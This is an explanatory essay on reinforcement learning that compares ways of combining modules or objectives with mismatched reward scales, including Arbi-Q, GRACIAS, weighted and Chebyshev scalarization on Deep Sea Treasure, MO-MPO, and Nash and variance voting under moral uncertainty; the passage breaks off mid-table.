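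- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no rule satisfies all five. The bunny has four actions.

If there are only two actions, each module can vote for the one it prefers and the majority wins. Each vote counts the same, whatever the module's reward scale. Majority voting can fail with three modules and three actions. Suppose one module ranks left above right above forward, the second ranks right above forward above left, and the third ranks forward above left above right. Two of the three prefer left to right, two prefer right to forward, and two prefer forward to left, so whichever action the agent takes, a majority prefers another.

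Arrow's theorem concerns rules that rank all the options, but an agent only needs to choose one action. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a similar theorem covers rules that pick a single winner. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), later versions of Arrow's theorem replaced two of the conditions in his 1950 paper with unanimity.

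The impossibility requires a slightly stronger scale condition than the one listed. The rule must ignore constants added to a module's values as well as multipliers. At the fork described earlier, the food module had values of 2 for left and 1 for right, and the wolf module had 0 and 0.5. If the agent multiplies the modules' values together instead of adding them, left gets 2 × 0 = 0 and right gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the bunny goes right. If the wolf module's values are ten times as large, left still gets 0 and right gets 5, so the choice is the same. When no value is negative, multiplying a module's values by a positive constant never changes this rule's choice. But adding 100 to the wolf module's original values gives 200 for left and 100.5 for right, and the bunny turns left.

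Each arbitration rule must break at least one condition. The sum rule breaks scale invariance and keeps the other four. A designer could restore scale invariance by dividing each module's values by their range, but then the rule depends on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the food module values left, right and forward at 2, 1 and 0, and the wolf module values them at 0, 0.5 and 0. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the values are 1, 0.5 and 0 for food and 0, 1 and 0 for the wolf. Right wins by 1.5 to 1. If the wolf then moves onto the forward path, and the wolf module's value for forward drops to −4.5, its rescaled values become 0.9, 1 and 0, and left wins by 1.9 to 1.5. The bunny switches from right to left because the value of forward changed, even though it would not have gone forward in either case. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) reports a similar problem with votes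 among moral theories.

Arbi-Q gives up non-dictatorship, if the arbitrator counts as a special module. Bhat and colleagues had already argued for what they called a "benevolent dictator" but had not specified how it should choose. Simpkins and Isbell write that the other conditions still hold "by Arrow's theorem". The theorem only rules out satisfying all five conditions together, but the others do hold for a trained Arbi-Q agent. For example, if all the modules prefer one action, the agent takes it whichever module is in control. In any one state a single module chooses the action, and the arbitrator only learns which module that should be. It can choose well because it has its own reward, which is information that the rules covered by the theorem don't have.

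### The arbitrator's reward is also an exchange rate

Simpkins and Isbell admit that it isn't obvious how to write that reward. They suggest asking why the agent pursues its goals (the bunny eats and avoids the wolf in order to live longer) or imagining the score of a video game. They also note that the reward encodes the trade-offs between modules, since food may matter more to some bunnies than to others.

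The LiveLongProsper reward gives the bunny 1 for a step on which it eats, 0 for a step on which the wolf catches it, and 0.5 for any other step. One meal therefore makes up for one death, which is a rather odd trade-off, and the average score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of steps with a meal and the share on which the wolf catches the bunny. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bunny that eats now and is caught on the next step collects 1 over the two steps, while one that stays safe but hungry collects 0.95. Despite its name, the reward favours the first bunny over those two steps. If a safe step without a meal earned 0.9 instead, the totals would be 1 and 1.71, and one death would cancel nine meals.

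The same arithmetic explains why the summing agent did well at first. The table adds up the two modules' rewards for each kind of step:

| Step | Sum of the original rewards | Sum with the wolf module times 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bunny eats | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The wolf catches the bunny | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |

The sum of the original rewards is exactly 2.2 times the score minus 1.1, so the summing agent was pursuing the score in different units, apart from any losses because each module sees only part of the grid. The multiplication changed its goal to one in which being caught cancels out ten meals. In the score, a death still cancelled out only one meal, so the agent's caution lowered its score. If a death had cancelled out ten meals in the score, the multiplied rewards would have matched it, and the original agent would have seemed reckless.

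The comparison also favours Arbi-Q because its arbitrator trains on the score used to rank the agents, while the summing agent never receives that score. A fairer test would let the summing agent use it too, for instance by trying several weights on the wolf module and keeping the one that scores best. A weight of 0.1 would cancel the multiplication. Humphrys used a genetic search to choose such weights for eight modules. The experiment does show that Arbi-Q can follow a given score without anyone adjusting the modules, which composability requires. In a new task, however, the programmer still has to decide on a sensible score before the arbitrator can learn anything.

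### Weights that change with the situation

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep Arbi-Q's tolerance of mismatched rewards and recover the sum rule's ability to compromise. In their method, GRACIAS, the arbitrator gives each module i a weight wᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 in every state s. The agent then takes the action with the largest weighted sum:

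Q_joint(s, a) = w₁(s)·Q₁(s, a) + … + w_N(s)·Q_N(s, a)

The arbitrator learns its weights from a global reward, using a method designed for continuous actions. The modules learn at the same time, each from its own reward. Equal weights in every state give the sum rule, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the rest gives Arbi-Q.

The arbitrator's task keeps changing because the modules do, and a weight that once worked well may later lead to a different action. Gupta and colleagues handle this by giving the modules a higher learning rate, so that their Q-values are nearly settled at each update of the slower arbitrator. They prove that under standard assumptions the system converges to a local optimum, but the proof covers modules that store their values in tables, and the experiments use neural networks.

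The experiments compared GRACIAS with Arbi-Q, the sum rule and a single deep network on three tasks: Bunny World, the standard driving problem Racetrack, and the Atari game Qbert. In this version of Bunny World, the bunny has to collect all the food while a predator follows it almost constantly. The first experiment used module rewards on which the sum rule was known to do badly. In Bunny World, the food module's rewards were much larger than the predator module's, so the summing agent ignored the predator and died quickly. GRACIAS learned a good policy on all three tasks, faster than the other methods. The single network eventually reached about the same level.

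Choosing a setting where summing fails shows that it can fail, but not how often. A further test on Bunny World is more informative because it compared every method on five reward scales. The sum rule was unstable and ended with a lower score on many of them. Arbi-Q behaved the same on all five but learned slowly and ended with poorer policies. GRACIAS did well on all five.

Gupta and colleagues also searched for reward scales that suited the sum rule. With these scales, the summing agent learned faster than the single network in Bunny World and was at first slightly ahead of GRACIAS, which had to learn its weights. They explain that one fixed scale is enough there because the predator module values all moves that don't lead to immediate death equally, so the food module only has to break ties. In Qbert, though, the summing agent never learned a good policy, even after long training. Gupta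 and colleagues believe that a module's importance in Qbert changes from state to state, so no fixed weight is right everywhere. If so, state-dependent weights do more than correct for differences in reward units, but the evidence for this comes from one game.

Arbi-Q does noticeably worse here than in Simpkins and Isbell's own experiment. The task may be part of the reason. When the predator is always close, the bunny can die if the food module has control, and it collects no food if the predator module does. In the 2019 version, the penalty for being caught was no larger than the reward for one meal. Gupta and colleagues also point out that Simpkins and Isbell plotted the two methods' learning curves on different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q had needed orders of magnitude more training than the summing agent.

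GRACIAS tolerates mismatched rewards, but it isn't strictly scale-invariant. In the row example with the food module multiplied by 10, the bunny goes left if the food weight is less than 0.75 times the wolf weight, which is true of about 38 percent of randomly drawn pairs of weights. With a multiplier of 1,000, the food weight must be less than 0.0075 times the wolf weight. Only about one random pair in 270 qualifies, so the arbitrator would probably take much longer to find one. GRACIAS also has to learn new weights if a programmer later replaces a module with one that has the same preferences but ten times the values, whereas Arbi-Q's behavior stays the same.

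This matters less when the arbitrator trains after the modules are finished. GRACIAS learned faster when Gupta and colleagues supplied one pretrained module. It also learned a good policy when they supplied all the modules pretrained and trained only the arbitrator.

### Combining separately trained policies in 2026

Recent work combines finished policies in several ways, mostly without having to compare rewards in different units. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an arbiter that selects among a bank of existing policies. The experimenters compared it with an "oracle" that was credited with the best result from running every policy on each test episode. The arbiter beat this oracle significantly on seven datasets, with success rates of 69 against 57 percent on one and 87 against 74 percent on another. The oracle has to keep one policy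 for a whole episode, so the arbiter's advantage must come from switching partway through, as Arbi-Q does. But the policies in the bank are alternative ways of reaching the same goal, so the arbiter has to judge which is more likely to succeed and doesn't need to weigh one goal against another.

Comparing numbers from separately trained sources can go badly even when the sources share a goal. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tests this on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself upright. Each step subtracts a point, and an attempt ends at −500. The fused agent combined decision rules from several training runs of the same task, and the rules conflicted on 89 percent of steps. Following the rule with the highest confidence returned −443, while picking among the candidates at random returned −187. When the experimenters rebuilt the rules to match the trained agents'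 greedy actions, the result reversed, with the confidence ranking returning −142 and random choice −234. The problem was therefore at least partly in how the first set of rules was made. The highest-value rule would make the same kind of comparison between modules from different authors, whose units also differ.

Another approach, auction-based scheduling, gives each module's policy a budget instead of a reward scale, and the policies bid for control at every turn. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) extends this approach from two objectives to more. Each objective is a property that the agent's path either satisfies or doesn't, so no reward needs scaling. A designer constructs each policy to win its own bidding game against all the others together. If every policy can do this within its budget, the combined agent satisfies every objective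 without a trade-off. This guarantee is unavailable when the bunny's only food lies beside the wolf, because the agent cannot satisfy both objectives there and has to give up some of one for the other.

In Shabadi and Mallik's auction, a policy's effective bids depend on its competitors' objectives as well as its own. A programmer who writes a module in isolation does not know which competitors it will meet, so matching units would not be enough to make its bids effective.

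## Treasure and time, two objectives in different units

The bunny's two modules had rewards on the same scale until Simpkins and Isbell multiplied one module's rewards by ten, but some objectives have no common scale to begin with. A salvage crew, for example, wants a lot of treasure and a short dive, but no fact about gold or time determines how many minutes an ounce is worth. Objectives like these, with no natural rate of conversion between their units, are called incommensurable.

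Peter Vamplew and colleagues built the standard test problem for such trade-offs, Deep Sea Treasure. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten squares wide and eleven deep, and moves up, down, left or right. Each step subtracts 1 from a time score. Reaching a treasure adds its value to a separate treasure score and ends the dive. A dive that finds nothing ends after 1,000 steps.

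The treasure values vary between publications. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original ten, which the table below shows with the number of steps on the shortest route to each. The last two columns add the treasure and time scores, using a different weight for treasure in each column.

| Treasure (units) | Steps | Total if a unit is worth 1 step | Total if a unit is worth 0.1 steps |
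|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −2.8 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | −4.7 |
| 5 | 7 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | −7.2 |
| 16 | 9 | 7 | −7.4 |
| 24 | 13 | 11 | −10.6 |
| 50 | 14 | 36 | −9.0 |
| 74 | 17 | 57 | −9.6 |
| 124 | 19 | 105 | −6.6 |

No treasure in the table is both larger and closer than another, so each is the best choice under some preference between treasure and time. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

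### The switching point

Linear scalarization is the sum rule with a fixed weight on each objective. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the cost of a step can stay at 1 while v stands for the worth of a unit of treasure. The deep treasure then beats the shallow one if

124v − 19 > v − 1

which means 123v > 18, or v > 18/123 ≈ 0.146.

Suppose the designer counts treasure in gold bars, gives the submarine 1 point per bar and subtracts 1 point per step. Then v is 1, and the submarine heads for the deep treasure. If a colleague records the same gold in crates of ten bars and gives 1 point per crate, the treasures range from 0.1 to 12.4 points. Each bar is now worth 0.1 points, which is below the switching point, so the submarine takes the single bar next to its starting square. Subtracting a point per second instead of per step has the same effect if a step takes ten seconds, even though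 neither change alters the environment or what anyone wants.

### Why no weight selects the middle treasures

No value of v makes any of the eight treasures in between the best choice. For example, the treasure of 50 units at 14 steps beats the shallow one only if 49v > 13, which requires v above 0.265, and beats the deep one only if 74v < 5, which requires v below 0.068. No number meets both conditions, and the same happens with the other seven. On a graph of treasure against steps, the straight line from the shallow treasure to the deep one passes through about 90 units at step 14, well above the 50 available there. A front that sags below the line between its ends is concave, and a weighted sum finds only the ends.

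Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) had already argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that this limit is fundamental. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé measured it in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They trained submarines by Q-learning, with separate Q-values for treasure and time, at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Weighted sums found two of the ten treasures, always the extremes.

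These submarines switched from the deep treasure to the shallow one between the seventh and eighth settings, where the weight on time rises from 0.6 to 0.7. They switched this early because Van Moffaert and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9. At a weight of 0.7, a unit of treasure is worth 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 steps, about three times the switching point without discounting. With discounting, the 124 units at the nineteenth step count as 18.6 and the nineteen steps count as 8.65, which raises the switching point to about 0.434, just above 0.43.

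Whether a middle treasure is worth choosing depends on whether a single dive matters or the average of many. Cassimon and colleagues distinguish the expected utility of the return, which applies to a single dive, from the utility of the expected return, which applies to the average. A crew that dives every day and cares about its yearly totals could toss a coin each morning to choose between the nearest and farthest treasures. It would average 62.5 units in 10 steps, which is better on both counts than 50 units in 14. A crew with one dive, 15 steps of air and a debt of 50 units needs the treasure at step 14, because the nearest treasure is worth too little and the crew would run out of air before reaching the farthest.

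### Normalizing each objective by its range

Range normalization gives the worst available option on each objective a score of 0 and the best a score of 1, whatever unit the treasure is measured in. Treasure ranges from 1 to 124 units and time from 1 to 19 steps, so an option that yields T units of treasure in n steps scores (T − 1)/123 for treasure and (19 − n)/18 for time.

With equal weights, the shallow treasure gets 0 + 1 and the deep one 1 + 0, so they tie. Dividing by the ranges values a unit of treasure at 18/123 of a step, which is the switching point. The two ends of any front with two objectives tie in the same way. Equal weights therefore don't favor either treasure, and a tiny change in either weight breaks the tie.

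Now add a treasure of 200 units at 40 steps. The ranges grow to 199 and 39, and the scores change:

| Option | Treasure score | Time score | Sum | Sum before the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, 1 step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 124 units, 19 steps | 0.618 | 0.538 | 1.157 | 1 |
| 200 units, 40 steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | not available |

The submarine now goes for the 124-unit treasure. It doesn't choose the new treasure, but adding that treasure raised the value of one unit from 0.146 steps to 39/199 ≈ 0.196 steps. Range normalization caused the same failure of independence with the bunny and the forward path.

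Even an unattractive option can change the ranges. An agent that estimates them from its own early dives will include some that wandered for 1,000 steps and found nothing. The ranges are then 124 for treasure and 999 for time, so a unit of treasure is worth about eight steps. Computing the ranges from the Pareto front alone would exclude the failed dives, but the 200-unit treasure would still count, and a designer seldom knows the front before training.

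### Utilities that are not weighted sums

Van Moffaert and colleagues proposed Chebyshev scalarization as a replacement. It keeps a reference point slightly better than the best value so far on each objective. For each action, it multiplies the shortfall from that point on each objective by the objective's weight and takes the largest result. It then selects the action for which this result is smallest.

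Suppose the reference point is 124 units and 1 step, with a weight of 0.15 on treasure and 0.85 on time. The 50-unit treasure falls short by 74 units and 13 steps, so its weighted shortfalls are 11.1 and 11.05, and its score is the larger, 11.1. The 74-unit treasure scores 13.6, the deepest 15.3 and the shallowest 18.45, so the 50-unit treasure is selected for its lowest score. But these shortfalls are in raw units, and if treasure is measured in crates of ten units instead, the same weights select the 2-unit treasure at 3 steps. Chebyshev scalarization handles the concave front, but its choice still depends on the units.

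Van Moffaert and colleagues reported that it found eight of the ten treasures. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with the same discount factor and found only three, compared with two for the weighted sum. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. Van Moffaert and colleagues credited one run at one weight setting with six solutions, so they probably counted policies that appeared during learning and were later lost. Shah and Jeewa noticed that both methods kept losing solutions found earlier.

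Shah and Jeewa also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many trade-offs at once. It found nine treasures but not the one with 24 units at 13 steps. Leaving that one out looks correct, although they count it as a miss. At a discount factor of 0.9, 24 units at the thirteenth step count as 6.78, while 16 units at the ninth step count as 6.89 and take less time, so the 24-unit treasure is not on the discounted front. Van Moffaert and colleagues' Chebyshev learner almost never found it either, and they blamed its closeness to the 50-unit treasure.

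A threshold avoids the need for an exchange rate between treasure and time. If the designer asks for the fastest option that provides at least 50 units, the submarine takes the treasure it can reach in 14 steps. *gTLO* (2022) applies this idea with a neural network to a non-convex version of the map. The designer has to know what is achievable, since no option provides 130 units, for example.

Constraints work in a similar way. The agent maximizes treasure subject to, say, an average dive of at most 15 steps. A common method, also used by developers of chat models, subtracts λ points for each step over the limit and learns the multiplier λ, raising it when dives run long and lowering it when they run short. At every moment, the agent is still maximizing a weighted sum, so it can only choose an extreme. When λ is below 123/18 ≈ 6.8, it takes the deep treasure and exceeds the limit, so λ rises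 until the agent switches to the shallow treasure, and then λ falls again. If it dives deep 78 percent of the time, it meets the limit on average and collects about 97 units per dive, but it breaks the limit on most dives, which would be unacceptable for a crew with only 15 steps of air.

### A limit on influence instead of a weight

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, let the designer state how far each objective may change the agent's behavior. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, repeats three steps:

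1. It estimates separate Q-values for each objective under the current policy, as Russell and Zimdars recommend.
2. For each objective k, it computes the action probabilities q_k that would most improve that objective, without moving further than ε_k from the current policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate.
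3. It fits one new policy to all the q_k together, with a further limit on the total change.

The solution to the second step is

q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k)

where π_old is the current policy and the temperature η_k is whatever number makes q_k use up its allowance ε_k. If someone multiplies an objective's rewards by 20, the Q-values grow twentyfold, the algorithm arrives at a temperature 20 times as high, and the ratio Q_k/η_k is the same as before. Adding a constant to the Q-values has no effect either.

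Suppose an agent chooses left or right with probability 0.5 each. One objective favors left and has an allowance of 0.01, and the other favors right and has an allowance of 0.002. The first can raise the probability of left to about 0.571, and the second can lower it to about 0.468. These limits are the same whether the objectives' action gaps are 1 or 1,000. The best fit to both is the average of the two probabilities, about 0.52, and repeated updates move the agent toward choosing left.

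This answers Humphrys's complaint about z-scores, since the designer still sets the strength of each drive through ε_k. Each objective has one temperature for all states, so it uses most of its allowance where its gaps are large and has little effect where they are small. The drawback, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't discuss, is that if an objective's gap becomes a hundred times larger in one state, its temperature rises and it loses influence in all the others, although nothing has changed there. Range normalization has a similar weakness.

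### How MO-MPO did in tests

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared MO-MPO with the same algorithm run on a weighted sum of the rewards. In the simplest test, one action was best for the first objective, another was best for the second, and a third was a compromise. Both methods chose the compromise under equal preferences and the best action for the preferred objective under unequal ones. When the researchers multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the weighted-sum method chose the best action for that objective even with a weight of 0.9 on the second, while MO-MPO's policies did not change.

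On Deep Sea Treasure, MO-MPO found all ten treasures and the weighted sum found eight. This is limited evidence for MO-MPO's advantage because the map replaced the original treasure values with ones from 0.7 to 23.7. These make the front convex, so a weighted sum can find the middle treasures too. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expected the weighted sum to find all ten with better-chosen weights. MO-MPO also had 303 settings to try, compared with 101 for the weighted sum. The experiment does not show what MO-MPO would do on the original concave map.

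The larger tests used simulated robots. The table gives the hypervolume of the policies that each method found. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes, measured from a fixed poor outcome, that at least one of those policies matches or beats. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, with a penalty on effort | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
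| The same, with the penalty multiplied by 10 | 26 million | 69 million |
| Robot hand turning a dial without "pain" | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand lifting and orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Humanoid imitating human movement | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the larger penalty, the weighted-sum humanoid no longer ran well, while MO-MPO's still did. The experiment kept the weights fixed, but a designer who noticed the change could have divided the weight on effort by about ten. So the result shows that MO-MPO saves the designer from having to notice such a change. The advantage disappears when the objectives do not conflict, as in the peg task. On the imitation task, the weighted sum covered more of the objective space, but partly with policies that gave one objective too much or too little priority.

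The limits still need tuning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues generally pick values between 0.001 and 0.1. Learning becomes unstable if a limit is too high and slow if it is too low. If the limit for a penalty is too high relative to the task's, the robot learns to do nothing, because that minimizes effort. The designer also cannot tell from the limits how much effort the robot will use for a given gain in speed, and has to train it to find out.

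### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their reward is a single number, which they wrote can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They considered multi-objective learning a special case and argued that a solution to the general problem would cover it.

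Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list of length one. They pointed out that no linear weighting favors options in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priority among objectives. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt almost at once when its goals change, whereas an agent with one reward has learned nothing that helps it adapt. Vamplew and colleagues see the same flexibility in animals, which trade food against drink at a rate that changes with hunger and thirst.

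The treasure map supports part of this reply, since a weighted sum does fail for eight treasures out of ten. But a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum. A designer who wants the 50-unit treasure can give a reward of 1 for a dive that brings back at least 50 units within 15 steps, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary Q-learner that observes a clock can then find the treasure at step 14. A single reward can also reproduce strict priority among ten options if one weight is large enough, and it fails to do so only when the outcomes form a continuum.

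The argument from changing goals is stronger. If the crew's air supply grows from 15 steps to 20, a submarine trained on that single point has learned nothing about the deeper treasures and must be retrained. A submarine that tracked treasure and time separately already knows the better route. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues take a position that fits both sides. They write that a user ultimately cares about a single number, but that it may be impossible, infeasible or undesirable to fix that number before learning starts.

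Vamplew and colleagues also make an argument from safety. Silver and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with an agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects and ends up building tools and companies to collect them. Vamplew and colleagues think this closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine consumes the world to make paperclips. They want safety and ethics to be separate objectives, so that overseers can see which trade-off an agent made and correct it. They admit that this would not guarantee control of a superhuman system. Separate objectives also wouldn't settle how to scale the rewards, since a safety reward in the wrong units can be outweighed, as time is when the submarine counts gold in bars.

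### The field in 2025 and 2026

Ropke (2026) observes, in a dissertation on agents that reason about trade-offs, that most work in reinforcement learning still assumes one objective. One of his contributions is to break a multi-objective problem into many single-objective ones, so that established methods can learn the Pareto front piece by piece.

Methods that avoid weights have their own difficulties. Pareto Q-learning stores its values in a table, and Shah and Jeewa could not run it on their larger problem, a four-room maze with three kinds of object to collect. They used weighted and Chebyshev sums instead, and 64 weight settings yielded at most 14 different solutions. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports a neural network that recovered the whole concave front of Deep Sea Treasure. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic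 environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a Q-learner applies a non-linear utility in a stochastic environment. There, the best next move may depend on what the agent has already collected, or on what would have happened if chance events had turned out differently, and Q-values for the current state contain neither.

Deep Sea Treasure is still in use. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026), for example, includes it in tests of agents that learn trade-offs by imitation. The default map in MO-Gymnasium's widely used version is the convex one, so a newcomer who trains on it will see a weighted sum do rather well.

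Weighted sums also remain common in practice. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, language models that look up information before they answer. The reward is the accuracy of the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the relevant documents. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, but a partly correct answer can outrank a more accurate one. An answer with an accuracy of 0.8 and no retrieval progress earns 0.8, while one with an accuracy of 0.6 and full progress earns 0.85. Before training, the experimenters checked on 3,840 saved attempts how often different weights would reverse a ranking.

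## Normalizing two moral theories so that each has an equal say

A salvage crew unsure how many minutes a bar of gold is worth can think about what it wants. An exchange rate between a broken rule and a lost life is harder to find, because people who disagree about morality disagree about that rate. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, considers an agent whose designer isn't sure which moral theory is right. The agent has one module per theory, and each module uses its theory's choice-worthiness in place of a reward. Choice-worthiness is a number for how strongly the theory recommends an action together with its outcome. Each theory also has a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 100 percent.

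The experiments use simplified versions of two theories. Utilitarianism counts everyone who gets hurt, while deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only the harm that the agent causes.

### A trolley on a grid

The test world is a grid version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley moves one square to the right at each step and will hit X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one person instead.

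| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

The obvious rule is the sum rule with the credences as weights. With 50 percent credence in each theory, the agent switches when X − 1 > 1, or X > 2. But a value of −10 for switching would represent deontology's preference just as well as −1, and the agent would then switch only when X > 11. X never went above 10 in the experiments, so with that value the agent would never switch. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with both values and found that the choice of scale strongly affected the outcome.

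Even closely related theories may lack a common unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose that a drug gives someone nine more years of life, and that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. Under both theories, treating two people of the same age is twice as good as treating one, but the exchange rate between the theories' units depends on whose life the designer uses to set it. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 25 − 16 = 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the values are 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

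### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a rule under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its scale. They call this principle proportional say. Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a voter, a separate neural network that learns to get the best total for its own theory:

1. Every voter starts the episode with the same budget.
2. At each step, each voter casts a positive or negative vote of any size on every available action.
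3. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each voter pays the absolute size of its votes out of its budget. If it overspends, the agent shrinks its votes to fit what is left, and it has no votes for the rest of the episode.

Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training aims for such an equilibrium between the voters. Multiplying a theory's values by ten doesn't change which votes serve it best, so the scale of those values doesn't affect the equilibrium.

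In the trolley world, both voters spend their whole budgets on their preferred action, and the theory with the higher credence wins. If deontology has 51 percent of the credence, the agent does nothing whether the trolley is about to hit two people or ten. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw stakes insensitivity. The flaw was milder when each episode had two trolley problems and each voter had one budget for both. The voters did not know how many people the second trolley would endanger, so they learned to save some of their budget when the first one endangered few.

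Another version adds a third option, pushing a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him. The side track now has two people on it.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is 5, the two rows are mirror images, and switching is 1 worse than the best option and 3 better than the worst under both theories. The credence-weighted sum picks switching whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 percent. Nash voting never picked switching, apart from small artifacts. Its agent pushed the man if utilitarianism had the higher credence and did nothing otherwise.

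This happens partly because each voter learns exactly how its opponent votes. In another test, the researchers drew each voter's theory at random during training from three candidates, one of them a made-up variant of deontology, so that no voter knew which theory it faced. The agent then sometimes chose the compromise.

### Variance voting

Both flaws arise because a voter can exaggerate a slight preference. Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, rules this out by requiring that votes be the theory's Q-values, changed only by a multiplier and an added constant. They show how the right multiplier follows from Nash voting if a vote costs its square and the sequence of states is fixed in advance, which they admit is a strong assumption. The constant affects every action equally, so the cheapest choice is to subtract the average Q-value. Each voter then uses the largest multiplier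 that its budget allows, which turns out to be one divided by the typical spread of its Q-values. The agent takes the action a with the highest total

C₁ · (Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s))/σ₁ + C₂ · (Q₂(s, a) − μ₂(s))/σ₂

Here C is a theory's credence and μ(s) is the mean of its Q-values over the actions in state s. To get σ, the agent computes the variance of the Q-values over the actions in each state, averages these variances over the states it visits, and takes the square root.

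This resembles the z-score that Humphrys rejected for his house robot, but σ is an average over many states, so a theory's vote is still larger in states where its values are further apart. The designer can also give one theory more influence than another by assigning it a higher credence.

Suppose the original trolley choice is the only decision in an episode and X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, as in training. The utilitarian gap between the actions is X − 1, and its σ is about 2.6. The deontological gap is always 1, and its σ is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent switches when (X − 1)/2.6 is greater than 1/0.5 = 2, which means X is above about 6.2. If switching costs deontology 10 instead of 1, its gap and its σ are both ten times as large, so the threshold stays the same.

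In the experiments, variance voting gave the same result at both scales, responded to the number of people at risk, and chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. In another version of the grid, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. With Q-learning, which makes the modules' value estimates too high, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which is bad under both theories. Sarsa almost eliminated the problem.

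The method failed in a world with a "doomsday" button:

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Neither theory favors the button, yet in many situations adding it made the agent stop switching and do nothing. The button raises the spread of the utilitarian values far more than the spread of the deontological values. In the one-decision simplification, the utilitarian σ rises from 2.6 to about 140 and the deontological σ from 0.5 to about 4.5. With equal credences, the agent would then switch only to save more than 32 people. The button did not affect Nash voting. Each method thus has a failure that the other avoids, in line with Arrow's theorem.

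These results are more illustrations than measurements. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once. When the agent's choices kept shifting during training, they showed the stage they judged closest to an equilibrium. Nash voting was unstable in several settings, and with two rounds of the three-option problem it never settled.

### Why equal variance and not equal range

The argument for normalizing by variance comes from philosophy. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed that a person who is unsure between moral theories should treat each theory's best available option as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize another statistic, such as the distance from the average option to the best.

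Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, answer that a statistic isn't arbitrary if it gives the theories an equal say. By this they mean that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. Range and variance both ignore the original scale, but they can disagree about which option to take. Suppose that two theories have equal credence and value four options as follows:

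| Option | Theory A | Theory B | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
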